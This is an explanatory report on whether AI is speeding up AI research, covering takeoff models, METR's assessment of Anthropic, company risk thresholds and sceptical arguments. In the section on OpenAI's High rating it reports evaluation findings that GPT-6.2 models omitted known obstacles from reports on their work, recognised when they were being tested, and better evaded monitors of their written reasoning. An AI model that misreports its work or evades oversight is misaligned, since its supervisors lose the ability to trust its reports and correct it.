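Training a new model from scratch takes about three months. As software doubles faster, that run would take up a growing share of each doubling time. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates the resulting delay by counting how many times software has to double before the pace of progress doubles.

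Davidson's central estimate in that note is that, without retraining, the pace of progress doubles after about five software doublings. With retraining, the company also has to halve the length of its training runs, or they will slow everything else down. It can do this by using one doubling of training efficiency to produce an equally capable model in half the time, instead of a better model in the same time. The pace of progress then doubles after six software doublings, so the acceleration takes about 20 per cent longer.

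Retraining matters more when the loop is fast, so it removes some of the most extreme scenarios but has little effect on moderate ones. If one doubling of software were enough to double the pace of progress, retraining would raise that to two. At the later model's median r of 1.2, doubling the pace already takes about 20 doublings, so one more makes little difference. The calculation assumes that a company can shorten a training run by spreading it over more chips. If it cannot, the delay could be much longer.

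Forethought's note also includes a simple simulation in which retraining causes a longer delay. It starts just after a company finishes a 100-day training run that produces AI able to do all the research. The company then uses half of its compute to find better algorithms and half to retrain continuously. The table gives the time until software would reach infinity in the equations, a stand-in for the time to reach some real limit.

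| Software doublings needed to double the pace | Months without retraining | Months with retraining, after a 100-day run | Months with retraining, after a 30-day run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 27 | 16 |
| 3 | 5 | 16 | 10 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.2 |

Retraining makes the explosion last two to three and a half times as long in these cases. This delay is longer than the 20 per cent from the simpler calculation because the simulation begins with a long training run and a sudden speed-up, while the simpler calculation assumes that companies have already been shortening their runs as progress accelerated. The delay therefore depends on whether automation arrives suddenly or gradually.

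Davidson concludes that a complete explosion in under ten months is unlikely if training still takes three months when the explosion begins. He considers it much more plausible if training runs have already shrunk to a month or less, or if improvements that need no retraining are large. When he and Houlden added retraining to their later model, the chance of three years of progress in one year hardly changed, going from 56 to 57 per cent. In simulations where progress slows, a company can let training take longer again, which probably offsets some of the delay in the others.

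### The AI Futures Model

AI 2027's takeoff forecast relied on guesses about how long people without AI help would take to get from each AI capability milestone to the next. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaced it with a single set of equations that models progress from present AI systems to superintelligence in three stages.

The first stage ends with an Automated Coder, a system that can replace a company's entire coding staff. The equations estimate when this happens by extending METR's time-horizon trend and adjusting for both slower growth in chips and staff and the help AI already gives researchers.

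In the second stage, AI's research taste improves until there is a superhuman AI researcher, whose taste matches that of the best person at the company. How long this takes depends on how much automated coding speeds up research, how good AI's taste already is when coding is automated, and how quickly that taste improves.

In the last stage, AI improves itself without human help. It passes a level the forecasters call Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which is at least as good as the best experts at virtually every cognitive task. Progress then either continues to superintelligence or stalls before that point until more chips are available.

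#### Acceleration from taste alone

Extra coding labour helps little when there are too few chips to run experiments, so a very fast takeoff usually depends on research taste. The AI Futures Project asks whether better taste alone, without more chips or faster coding, would make each doubling of research speed come sooner than the last. It calls this outcome a taste-only singularity.

The speed and extent of the takeoff depend on three quantities: how much more the best researchers learn from an experiment than typical researchers do, how quickly AI's research taste improves as effective compute grows, and how quickly new ideas become harder to find. In the median case, each doubling takes 20 per cent longer than the last. Under AI 2027's assumptions, each takes about 30 per cent less time than the last.

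If the first doubling of research speed takes three months, four doublings (a 16-fold speed-up) would take about 16 months with the new median and under eight months with the old assumptions. The difference comes mostly from a new estimate of how fast AI's research taste, or skill at choosing experiments, improves. The forecasters based this estimate on how quickly AI had moved from the level of ordinary people to that of the best people on various measures. These measures cover other skills, so they are indirect evidence about taste.

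The uncertainty is wide. Successive doublings get faster in 38 per cent of the simulations, and in 17 per cent they speed up at least as sharply as AI 2027 assumed. Even when research taste alone is too weak to make doublings faster, takeoff can be fast because the company keeps adding chips and automated coding contributes a little.

| | Forethought | AI Futures Project |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | AI that does all AI research | Present AI systems |
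| Computing power | Fixed | Keeps growing |
| What improved software provides | More research labour, with better ability converted into extra copies | Mainly better research taste |
| Chance that the loop accelerates without more chips | About 60% | 38%, from taste alone |
| Main result | 57% chance of three years of progress in one | 26% chance of superintelligence within a year of the Automated Coder, 43% within three |

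The last row of the table uses Eli Lifland's parameters. In his overall forecast he raised the one-year chance to 30 per cent and the three-year chance to 60 per cent, because the equations leave out AI's help with making chips and the possibility that companies would shift to research that needs fewer experiments. His colleague Daniel Kokotajlo trusts the model less on takeoff than on the arrival of the Automated Coder. He expects arguments about how to model takeoff to matter more for now than better measurements of the parameters.

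The two models' main results are not directly comparable, because three years of ordinary progress in one year might leave AI well short of superintelligence if it started as an Automated Coder with poor judgement. But in both models, the threshold for acceleration lies within the range of reasonable estimates, and progress can be fast without crossing it.

### How the forecasts moved in 2026

When the AI Futures Project released the model, its forecast for coding automation was three to five years later than under its previous model, mainly because in the new model AI sped up research less before coding was fully automated. Lifland's median date for the Automated Coder was mid-2032, with a 10 per cent chance by mid-2027 and a 10 per cent chance after 2085. Kokotajlo's median was late 2029.

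The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in April, moved Kokotajlo's median to mid-2028 and Lifland's by a similar amount. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), published in August, moved their dates only slightly but changed the method to give most weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that the part above 1 was doubling every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. For the part above 1 to grow from 1 to 19 takes about four and a quarter doublings, or 21 months, which gives a date of spring 2028.

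Kokotajlo got much the same date by extrapolating separately from company revenue and from time horizons. This is somewhat reassuring, but all three estimates depend on his guesses about where coding automation lies on each scale, and the forecasters admit they may have favoured values that fitted their existing views.

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* also changed the takeoff forecast. The equations now included the time needed to train a model before new methods take effect, which made very fast takeoffs less likely. Evidence on research taste pointed toward a faster takeoff. Early results from P-Zero Research suggested that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 matched human experts at judging research on tasks with checkable answers, and Lifland raised his estimate of how quickly AI's research taste improves. According to the AI Futures Project, differing estimates of this speed are the main reason Kokotajlo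 expects a faster takeoff than Lifland.

The largest shift came in November. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, responded to METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because of AI. They calculated that, judging by the part of the speedup due to AI, reality was five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. All of them now thought a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive during 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down. In August, even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given it a 50 per cent chance of arriving before 2029.

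The forecast is sensitive to this one new estimate, for which METR gave a range of 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. The forecasters published in a hurry and warned of possible errors, but thought these very unlikely to change the main conclusion. The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent. The post also reports that Paul Christiano, long the best-known advocate of a "slow" takeoff, now thinks AI is on pace for very rapid progress very soon.

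### The September 2026 paper

The paper by Chan and colleagues gives fewer numbers than either model but carries more institutional weight. Its 22 authors include Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic, Hinton and Bengio. They claim that AI is on track to automate most AI research within a few years, and possibly all of it, and that the existing evidence is consistent with an intelligence explosion following, though they do not predict one. Davidson and Eth are also among the authors, so the paper does not independently confirm Forethought's work.

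The paper extrapolates its date for automation from the length of tasks that AI can complete, which has doubled about every three months since 2024, according to METR. If that continues, by mid-2028 AI will finish tasks that take a skilled person several months, which covers many research projects. The paper calls this forecast tentative, and finishing a well-defined project is different from deciding which project to pursue.

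The paper's supplement also calculates how quickly progress would accelerate after full automation. Based on the average of Ho and Whitfill's results for three fields of AI research, each doubling of software would take 76 per cent as long as the one before. The first would take four and a half months, the recent doubling time for training efficiency. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress would be more than ten times as fast, so a year's progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

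This starts slower than Forethought's median, because it leaves out the immediate jump from replacing a few thousand researchers with millions. It then accelerates much more, partly because of a questionable average value of 1.4 for λ, the parameter for duplicated effort. At that value, doubling the number of researchers would more than double the speed of progress. With Forethought's λ of 0.6 and the same r, the tenfold speed-up would take about three years.

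The calculation also ignores shortages of chips and data. Ho and Whitfill's estimates fall below 1 when adjusted for a fixed supply of chips, and even without that adjustment, the 90 per cent ranges for two of the three fields extend below 1. The 17-month figure is best read as the result if the optimistic estimates hold and nothing else slows progress.

Chan and colleagues accept that the true r could be lower or higher than these estimates. They are also unsure how far software can improve, and unsure about delays from training runs and long experiments, for which they find no direct evidence. Superhuman AI might not transform other fields at the same speed, since new materials need supply chains and medical treatments need trials.

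### Slower expectations

Some forecasters expect the feedback loop to stop much sooner. Davidson and Houlden cite Erdil and Barnett, who doubt that a software intelligence explosion could bring more than one order of magnitude of algorithmic progress. On Forethought's scale, that is about one year of ordinary progress, after which further progress would depend on new chips again. Takeoff could still be fast if this progress took only a few weeks, but AI would not get far beyond its starting point.

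Other experts put the starting point decades away. In a 2023 survey of AI academics that the AI Futures Project cites, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every possible task and 2116 for the full automation of all occupations. These milestones are closely related, so the 69-year gap suggests that the answers depend heavily on the wording of the question. The survey also predates AI systems that write most of the code at AI companies. It is weak evidence about the date and contains no estimate of the speed of takeoff. Someone could expect human-level AI in 2047 and superintelligence a year later.

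### What happens to a lead

A fast takeoff would also widen the capability gap between competing developers. Suppose two companies improve at the same pace, and one is three months ahead. The leader then automates its research and progresses ten times as fast. The rival needs three months to reach the point where the leader sped up, and in that time the leader makes 30 months of progress at the old pace. The rival then speeds up too and remains three months behind, but the gap between their systems is now much larger. At the recent growth rate of effective compute, a three-month lead means having about 1.8 times as much effective compute, and a 30-month lead means having about 300 times as much.

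How much a lead grows depends on the speed-up. In Forethought's median estimate, software progress is eight times as fast and overall progress with chips held fixed is about four times as fast, so a three-month lead becomes a 12-month lead. If the leader keeps accelerating, the gap keeps growing even after the rival automates its research. The rival closes the gap if the leader slows down as it approaches the limits of software.

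A rival that is already using AI in its research also loses less ground. If it progresses five times as fast as normal while the leader progresses ten times as fast, it covers the original three-month gap in 18 days, during which the leader makes only six months of ordinary progress. Gradual automation makes this more likely, since companies would then speed up at similar times. Kokotajlo does not expect any company to have as large a lead as OpenBrain has in AI 2027.

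Theft could remove a lead much faster than research could. If the rival steals the leader's newest model after two months and needs another month to put it to work, it is ten months of ordinary progress behind instead of 30. It also has the automated researchers that produced the speed-up. According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI yet has security good enough to keep out criminal hacking groups and disloyal insiders, though protection of the models themselves may be better.

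Copying is slower than theft. Rivals can learn from published methods, departing staff and the outputs of publicly sold models, but a company that keeps its best systems for internal research gives them little to copy. By one measure, Chinese models were about four months behind the leading American ones in mid-2026, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* suggests that the true gap is larger. The forecasters estimate China's share of computing power at roughly 12 per cent, so even with a stolen model, a Chinese company could run fewer copies and experiments than the company that built it.

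Chan and colleagues worry about the same effect between states. A government could turn a modest lead in military research, for example in cyber operations, into a decisive one, and rivals who expected this might threaten or attack before the lead grew too large. The spread of technology and advances that help defenders more than attackers could both reduce that danger.

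## Is AI already speeding up AI research?

The estimate that led the AI Futures Project to bring forward its forecasts in November 2026 came from an investigation inside Anthropic. From 12 August to 29 October, a small team from METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and METR published its conclusions on 5 November. Most of what outsiders know about such speedups comes from the AI companies. METR takes no payment for its work, according to the broadcaster KSL, though the companies give it access to their models.

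METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. It attributed most of the current acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. These conclusions, which thezvi quotes at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, surprised METR's researchers, who had expected to find no substantial acceleration.

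### What METR saw inside Anthropic

METR studied benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of past efficiency gains, the compute used in each kind of training, headcount, the volume of code staff produced and spending on AI agents. It also read internal surveys and documents about work that AI had done on its own, and interviewed about 15 people. According to thezvi, Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive in a few cases. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or its unreleased models.

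The clearest measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* quotes a METR comparison in which the past year's gain on benchmarks equals the gain between October 2023 and October 2025.

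This result depends partly on unreleased models, three of which finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Anthropic called them Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4 for METR's purposes. Anthropic had earlier published an estimate of 1.7 in its documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes these newer models. The internal models also make it much harder to argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace, a case that thezvi notes one could make from public models alone.

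METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, although models usually improve when companies train them with more compute. It tentatively estimated that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. If Anthropic is progressing at twice its old pace, AI supplies 0.8 of the additional 1.0. Without AI, Anthropic would be progressing at 1.2 times its old pace, so AI multiplies overall progress by 2/1.2, or about 1.7.

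METR thought other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began. After interviewing the people involved, Anthropic had similarly attributed the gains it could identify in Mythos to human research. A company can therefore speed up for ordinary reasons, such as a good discovery, before AI contributes much, which makes the 80 per cent figure hard to check from outside.

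Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up their work mainly as an assistant. METR understood that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, though researchers described "signs of life" suggesting that it soon might. METR also found no shortage of ideas, data, training compute or experiment compute that would prevent further progress within 12 months. It had little confidence in this finding because its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more details.

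### How firm is the twofold estimate?

Lorica reports that METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when it included models from other companies.

| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| AECI, without the newest unreleased models | 1.7 |
| AECI, with the newest unreleased models | 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) |
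| AECI, other ways of analysing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from other companies included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 (1.3 to 3) |

A figure of 1.1 would mean that almost nothing had changed, so the benchmark data alone leave the size of the acceleration uncertain. The index also has no natural unit, which weakens any estimate based on it. Twice as many points a year means twice the growth in effective compute only if each point represents the same amount of growth everywhere on the scale.

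METR gave reasons for suspecting an error in either direction. The AECI consists of tasks whose answers are easy to check, and AI may be improving faster on these than on messier work. Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look faster by comparison. METR may also have given too little weight to causes other than AI. On the other side, uncutnews' *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German reprint of the assessment, lists evidence that some growth rates had recently risen further and that the AECI had sometimes understated the growth of AI's real-world effects.

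#### The evidence nobody outside can see

METR submitted a report of about 100 pages. The terms of the investigation allowed Anthropic to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR kept the right to publish its conclusions and to say when they depended on missing material. According to uncutnews, METR acknowledged that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that the public would have to trust its judgement far more than was ideal.

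Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the cuts in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that explaining exactly what drives the speed-up would give away commercial secrets and show other companies how to go faster, which would increase the danger METR was worried about. He said many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that AI was speeding up the company's research by an amount that was hard to state exactly.

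The redactions weaken the case because outsiders can examine the 1.9 and its confidence interval, but not the analysis of bottlenecks or the reasons for attributing 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI. The findings on bottlenecks and AI's share matter most for a feedback loop. METR's reputation and its earlier scepticism give some reason to believe them. The researchers also disagreed, and "about two" is the view of most but not all of the team.

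### From twice the progress to ten times the labour

If a company's overall rate of progress doubles, it must have sped up its researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates how much more in three steps. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the investigation and did not see the unredacted report.

1. Training compute is growing no faster than before, so software has to supply all the extra speed. If compute used to provide half of all progress, software must now improve three times as fast, because the average of 1 and 3 is 2. If compute provided a third, software must improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3, which allows for doubt about the size of the speed-up and about AI's share of it.
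2. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, software progress speeds up only with the square root of labour, so labour has to rise by the square of the speed-up, or 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner. Anthropic's human workforce still grows at about its old rate, so AI has to contribute more and more merely to hold the new pace. Cotra therefore raises the estimate to about 10.

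The third step is the loosest. To see how it works, suppose that software efficiency and research effort both normally triple each year, so that r is 1. If s is the speed of software progress compared with its old pace, and t is the number of years since it sped up, then

labour uplift needed = s² × 9^((s − 1) × t)

At t = 0, this gives Cotra's 4 to 9. After three months, it gives about 7 for a twofold software speed-up and 27 for a threefold one. Ten is a reasonable figure within that range, though it depends heavily on how long AI has been driving the faster pace. Cotra calls the estimate very uncertain and says substantially more or less is plausible.

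#### What a tenfold uplift means

A tenfold uplift usually adds more to a researcher's output than nine new colleagues would, since a team of ten rarely does ten times as much useful work an hour as one person. Cotra asks readers to imagine that each researcher experiences ten days for every day that passes outside, and can think, read, talk and write at ten times the normal speed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives an equivalent definition, in which a company with a fourfold uplift would be indifferent between keeping its AI systems and giving them up for staff who could each do four hours of work in every hour without tiring.

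By that definition, the company's own figures look very high. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees who used its most capable internal model reported that it made them, on average, about 12 times as productive in October. A few months earlier, they had reported half that for Claude Mythos 5. Cotra finds the 12 surprisingly close to the calculated 10.

The agreement offers limited support, because METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. Employees answered with little effort, and one person's gain does not fully carry over to the company. People also tend to report how much faster they work, which overstates how much more they achieve. In a survey by METR (2026), participants said that AI tools made them 3 times as fast, but estimated that the value of their work was only 1.4 to 2 times as high. Redwood Research thought that even the earlier report of a fourfold gain was very unlikely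 to be true in the strict sense.

An estimate based on counts of code is lower, though it is from an earlier date. Anthropic's engineers merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, since it measures quantity. Kwa (2026) starts from the same count and estimates a more than twofold gain, assuming that the code is as good and as concise as before. Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree with these assumptions.

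Overall progress also changes much less than labour does, so a large error in the polls would change it only slightly. The table applies the first two steps of Cotra's calculation in reverse, assuming that half of all progress previously came from compute.

| Labour uplift | Speed of software progress | Speed of overall progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 2.4 | 1.7 |
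| 9 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| 12 | 3.5 | 2.2 |
| 25 | 5.0 | 3.0 |

If employees overstated their uplift by a factor of two, overall progress would still be about 1.7 times its old pace. By the same arithmetic, METR's plausible range of 1.3 to 3 corresponds to a labour uplift of about 2.6 to 25. So we can't tell from the benchmark trend whether researchers work 3 times or 20 times as fast, and a poll result within so wide a range confirms very little.

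### The companies' own thresholds

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safety measures the company will take as its models become more capable. The version in force since July 2026 includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress" due to AI. According to Cotra, Anthropic reaches this threshold when overall capabilities progress is, or is expected to be, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI's automation of research is a plausible cause.

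Anthropic said in its IPO filing in early November that it "may imminently meet" this definition. Cotra reads METR's assessment as showing that Anthropic already has. That conclusion depends on the baseline. METR compared the present with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, while the policy refers to the fastest sustained rate before AI helped much. If that earlier rate was 20 per cent above METR's baseline, Anthropic's progress would have to reach 2.4 times METR's baseline to cross the threshold. METR itself suspects that Anthropic's growth was unusually low in those years, so the choice of baseline could change the answer.

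Anthropic had been more cautious in the summer. In its August risk report, which covers February to July, it said that AI made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). The company still rated the risk from automated research as "low", but with noticeably less conviction than before, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). This was partly because its models had reached the top of its best task-based tests, which could no longer measure further improvement.

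METR reviewed the public report, a private version of it and other internal data, and concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic's previous report, from February 2026, for not adequately supporting its conclusion about automated research. Anthropic had relied on a survey of its own staff with too few participants and overly coarse questions. It had also overlooked the chance that AI might greatly accelerate research before fully automating it, which is close to what METR reported in November.

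McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis "in the coming weeks", including where the company stands against its policy. That analysis could settle the baseline question if Anthropic specifies which earlier period counts as the fastest sustained one.

#### Claude's share of the work

Anthropic also tracks how much of its AI research Claude "leads", meaning that Claude does the work under human supervision. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, it estimated that this share rose from under 1 per cent in February 2026 to 26 per cent in August. Claude models produced the ratings, so the measure depends on their judgement of their own work.

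thezvi quotes an extrapolation by the writer Benjamin Todd, in which Claude would lead Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and plausibly come close to automating all of it by the end of that year. A share of tasks is an awkward thing to extrapolate, however, since the remaining tasks still limit the overall speed. If Claude sped up its 26 per cent of the work without limit and the rest went on as before, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. The index is more useful as a sign of how quickly the human share is shrinking than as a measure of speed.

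#### OpenAI's High rating

OpenAI rates its models by the danger they could pose in several areas, including AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up the development of new AI. On 17 November 2026, it rated GPT-6.2 Astra as High in this area, the first model with that rating that it had released to the public. GPT-6.2 Sol, a cheaper model released alongside it, did not reach the threshold, according to OpenAI's summary, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

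The rating probably depends on more than coding skill, since the two models received different ratings despite scoring almost the same on a programming test. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that Sol scores less than half a per cent below Astra on that test, FrontierCode 2.0, at about a fifth of the cost. Astra has a clearer advantage over its predecessor on scientific work from the command line, with a gain of 9 per cent on one benchmark, and on long professional tasks, where it scored 5.2 per cent higher than GPT-6 Astra at less than a third of the cost. A fall in cost of that size matters to a feedback loop almost as much as a gain in ability, since the same chips may be able to run more automated researchers.

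In OpenAI's evaluations, both new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when they reported on their work. This is a serious fault in an automated researcher because its human supervisors rely on its reports to decide what to try next. Astra also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at avoiding detection by systems that monitor its written reasoning. OpenAI responded to the rating by extending its monitoring and tightening its filters for dangerous requests.

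OpenAI's High rating describes what a model can do and does not measure how much faster the company's research has become. Anthropic's threshold concerns the speed of progress, which makes it difficult to compare the two companies on this question. OpenAI has not published an assessment like METR's. It aims to have an AI researcher able to advance deep learning by March 2028 and says it is making strong progress.

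### The sceptics' case

*Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026), published on 27 September, five weeks before METR's assessment, makes the fullest sceptical argument. Ramez Naam, a futurist and novelist known for early predictions of cheap solar power, accepts that AI already helps to improve itself and expects rapid progress compared with almost any other technology. But he argues that the feedback loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away.

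He argues that AI does better on benchmarks than on the open-ended problems researchers work on, so curves based on test scores exaggerate its contribution. He also sees sharply diminishing returns. Steady progress has taken exponentially growing resources, and ideas are getting harder to find, so better AI may be necessary just to prevent a slowdown. He saw no sign of runaway acceleration in the data available in September, and he concludes from OpenAI's figures that the loop is weak.

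METR's assessment weakens Naam's point about acceleration, because he could see only published data and the three unreleased models strengthen the evidence that Anthropic has sped up. A doubling is still far from runaway growth. His point about diminishing returns still holds, and Cotra makes the same one, since the third step of that calculation is that AI has to keep improving to sustain a faster pace. Naam and Cotra disagree about how much it will improve.

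Cunningham and colleagues estimate the loop's strength at a little under 0.6, while Naam's estimate is equivalent to 0.1 or 0.2 if he is measuring the same thing. Both are below the threshold of 1. Naam allows that he could be wrong, noting that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI. Noah Smith, the economics writer who published Naam's essay, was agnostic about its argument because it rests on many assumptions.

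#### Who sets the tasks?

Dean Ball, who now works at OpenAI, raises a different objection in a Hyperdimensional essay. METR measured progress on well-specified tasks, and he suspects that human researchers usually specified them, in pursuit of goals that managers had chosen. The essay separates weak recursion, where AI is an input to better AI, from strong recursion, where AI designs its successor on its own. Ball sees ample evidence of weak recursion at both Anthropic and OpenAI, but almost none of strong recursion.

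METR's findings support his view of the present, since Anthropic's staff described AI mainly as an assistant. His distinction matters a great deal for who controls AI development, but less for its speed. In the simple calculations above, a tenfold labour uplift has the same effect on progress whether people or AI systems choose the tasks, though an uplift that depends on people's choices may stop growing once those choices become the bottleneck.

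#### More chips for the agents

Ball's objection about computing power is more damaging. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but companies also use chips to run AI agents that write code, design experiments, generate training data and analyse results. Every leading developer has greatly expanded this use since METR's baseline period, so some of the speed-up may come from buying more chips. Ball mentions two other sceptics, David Holtz of OpenAI and Seb Krier of Google DeepMind, who were speaking for themselves. Between them, the sceptics said that the evidence lacks empirical rigour, partly because of the redactions, and that compute spending is growing faster than Anthropic's capabilities.

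For a software intelligence explosion, it matters whether the extra labour came from better software or from more chips. Suppose Anthropic's agents do ten times as much useful work as a year ago, and the company runs them on five times as many chips. If the number of chips had stayed fixed, better software would only have doubled the labour, and by the square-root rule software would have improved only 1.4 times as fast.

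METR had Anthropic's figures for spending on agents over time and for improvements in how efficiently its models run, so it could make this separation, but the public version omits those figures. Until Anthropic releases them, Ball's objection counts strongly against using the twofold estimate as evidence about progress with a fixed supply of chips. It is a much weaker reason to doubt that progress has sped up, because a company that speeds up by buying chips for its agents is still moving faster.

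Some of the trend may also come from a one-time shift of compute to reinforcement learning. *METR Time Horizons*, an online analysis, reports that the time horizons METR measures have been growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. It expects growth to slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of companies' computing budgets and can no longer grow by taking compute from elsewhere. If such a shift contributed to Anthropic's gains on checkable tasks, some of those gains would be temporary. METR examined compute for reinforcement learning as well as for pretraining, so it is less likely to have missed a large effect.

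### Would a twofold speed-up sustain itself?

Cotra argues that naively extrapolating from METR's finding leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds, with better AI speeding up researchers further and those researchers improving AI sooner. Similarly, thezvi says that Anthropic may be less than a year from full recursive self-improvement on a naive extrapolation.

The extrapolation assumes that each improvement in AI helps research enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. It also assumes that the square-root rule still holds when labour is hundreds of times greater, so that scarce compute for experiments never caps progress. Finally, it assumes that gains on well-specified tasks bring similar gains in choosing what to research. METR's assessment provides no direct evidence on any of these assumptions.

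The earlier formula helps show how demanding the first assumption is. Suppose again that r is 1 and that software is improving three times as fast as it used to, which makes overall progress twice as fast. If AI's contribution to research stopped growing, software progress would fall from 3 times its old pace to about 1.6 times after six months and 1.3 times after a year. Overall progress would fall from 2 times to about 1.3 and then 1.1. Progress would slow because researchers would have used up many of the easier ideas and would have only ordinary growth in staff and chips to find harder ones.

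For the pace to stay at three times the old one for a year, the labour uplift would have to grow 81-fold. The polls suggest that it doubled within a few months, but doubling every four months is only eightfold growth a year. That would keep software improving at about twice its old pace, and overall progress at about 1.5 times. If r were 2 instead, ninefold growth a year would be enough to hold the threefold speed-up, and faster growth would increase it. A twofold speed-up is therefore compatible with a loop that strengthens or one that fades, depending on the returns to research.

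If METR is right about the size and cause of the acceleration, and Anthropic's experiment compute kept growing at about its old rate, a very low elasticity of substitution between labour and experiment compute looks unlikely. With equal weights on the two, no increase in labour could speed up software progress threefold at an elasticity of 0.5. A threefold speed-up would take a labour uplift of about 23-fold at 0.71, about 12-fold at 0.83 and 9-fold at 1. METR reported that it saw no experiment bottleneck, but its public statement about growth covers only training compute.

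A second year of the same measurements would be much more informative than the first. If Anthropic's training compute kept growing at its usual rate and AECI scores rose steadily at twice the old pace, AI's contribution would have to be growing fast enough to offset the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas. A rise to three or four times the old pace would be the first good evidence of compounding, while a drift back towards the old pace would suggest a one-off gain from AI. But the confidence interval is still 1.5 to 2.8 after a full year of data, so telling these outcomes apart would probably take many months. A loop as fast as the one Cotra extrapolates would be mostly over by then.
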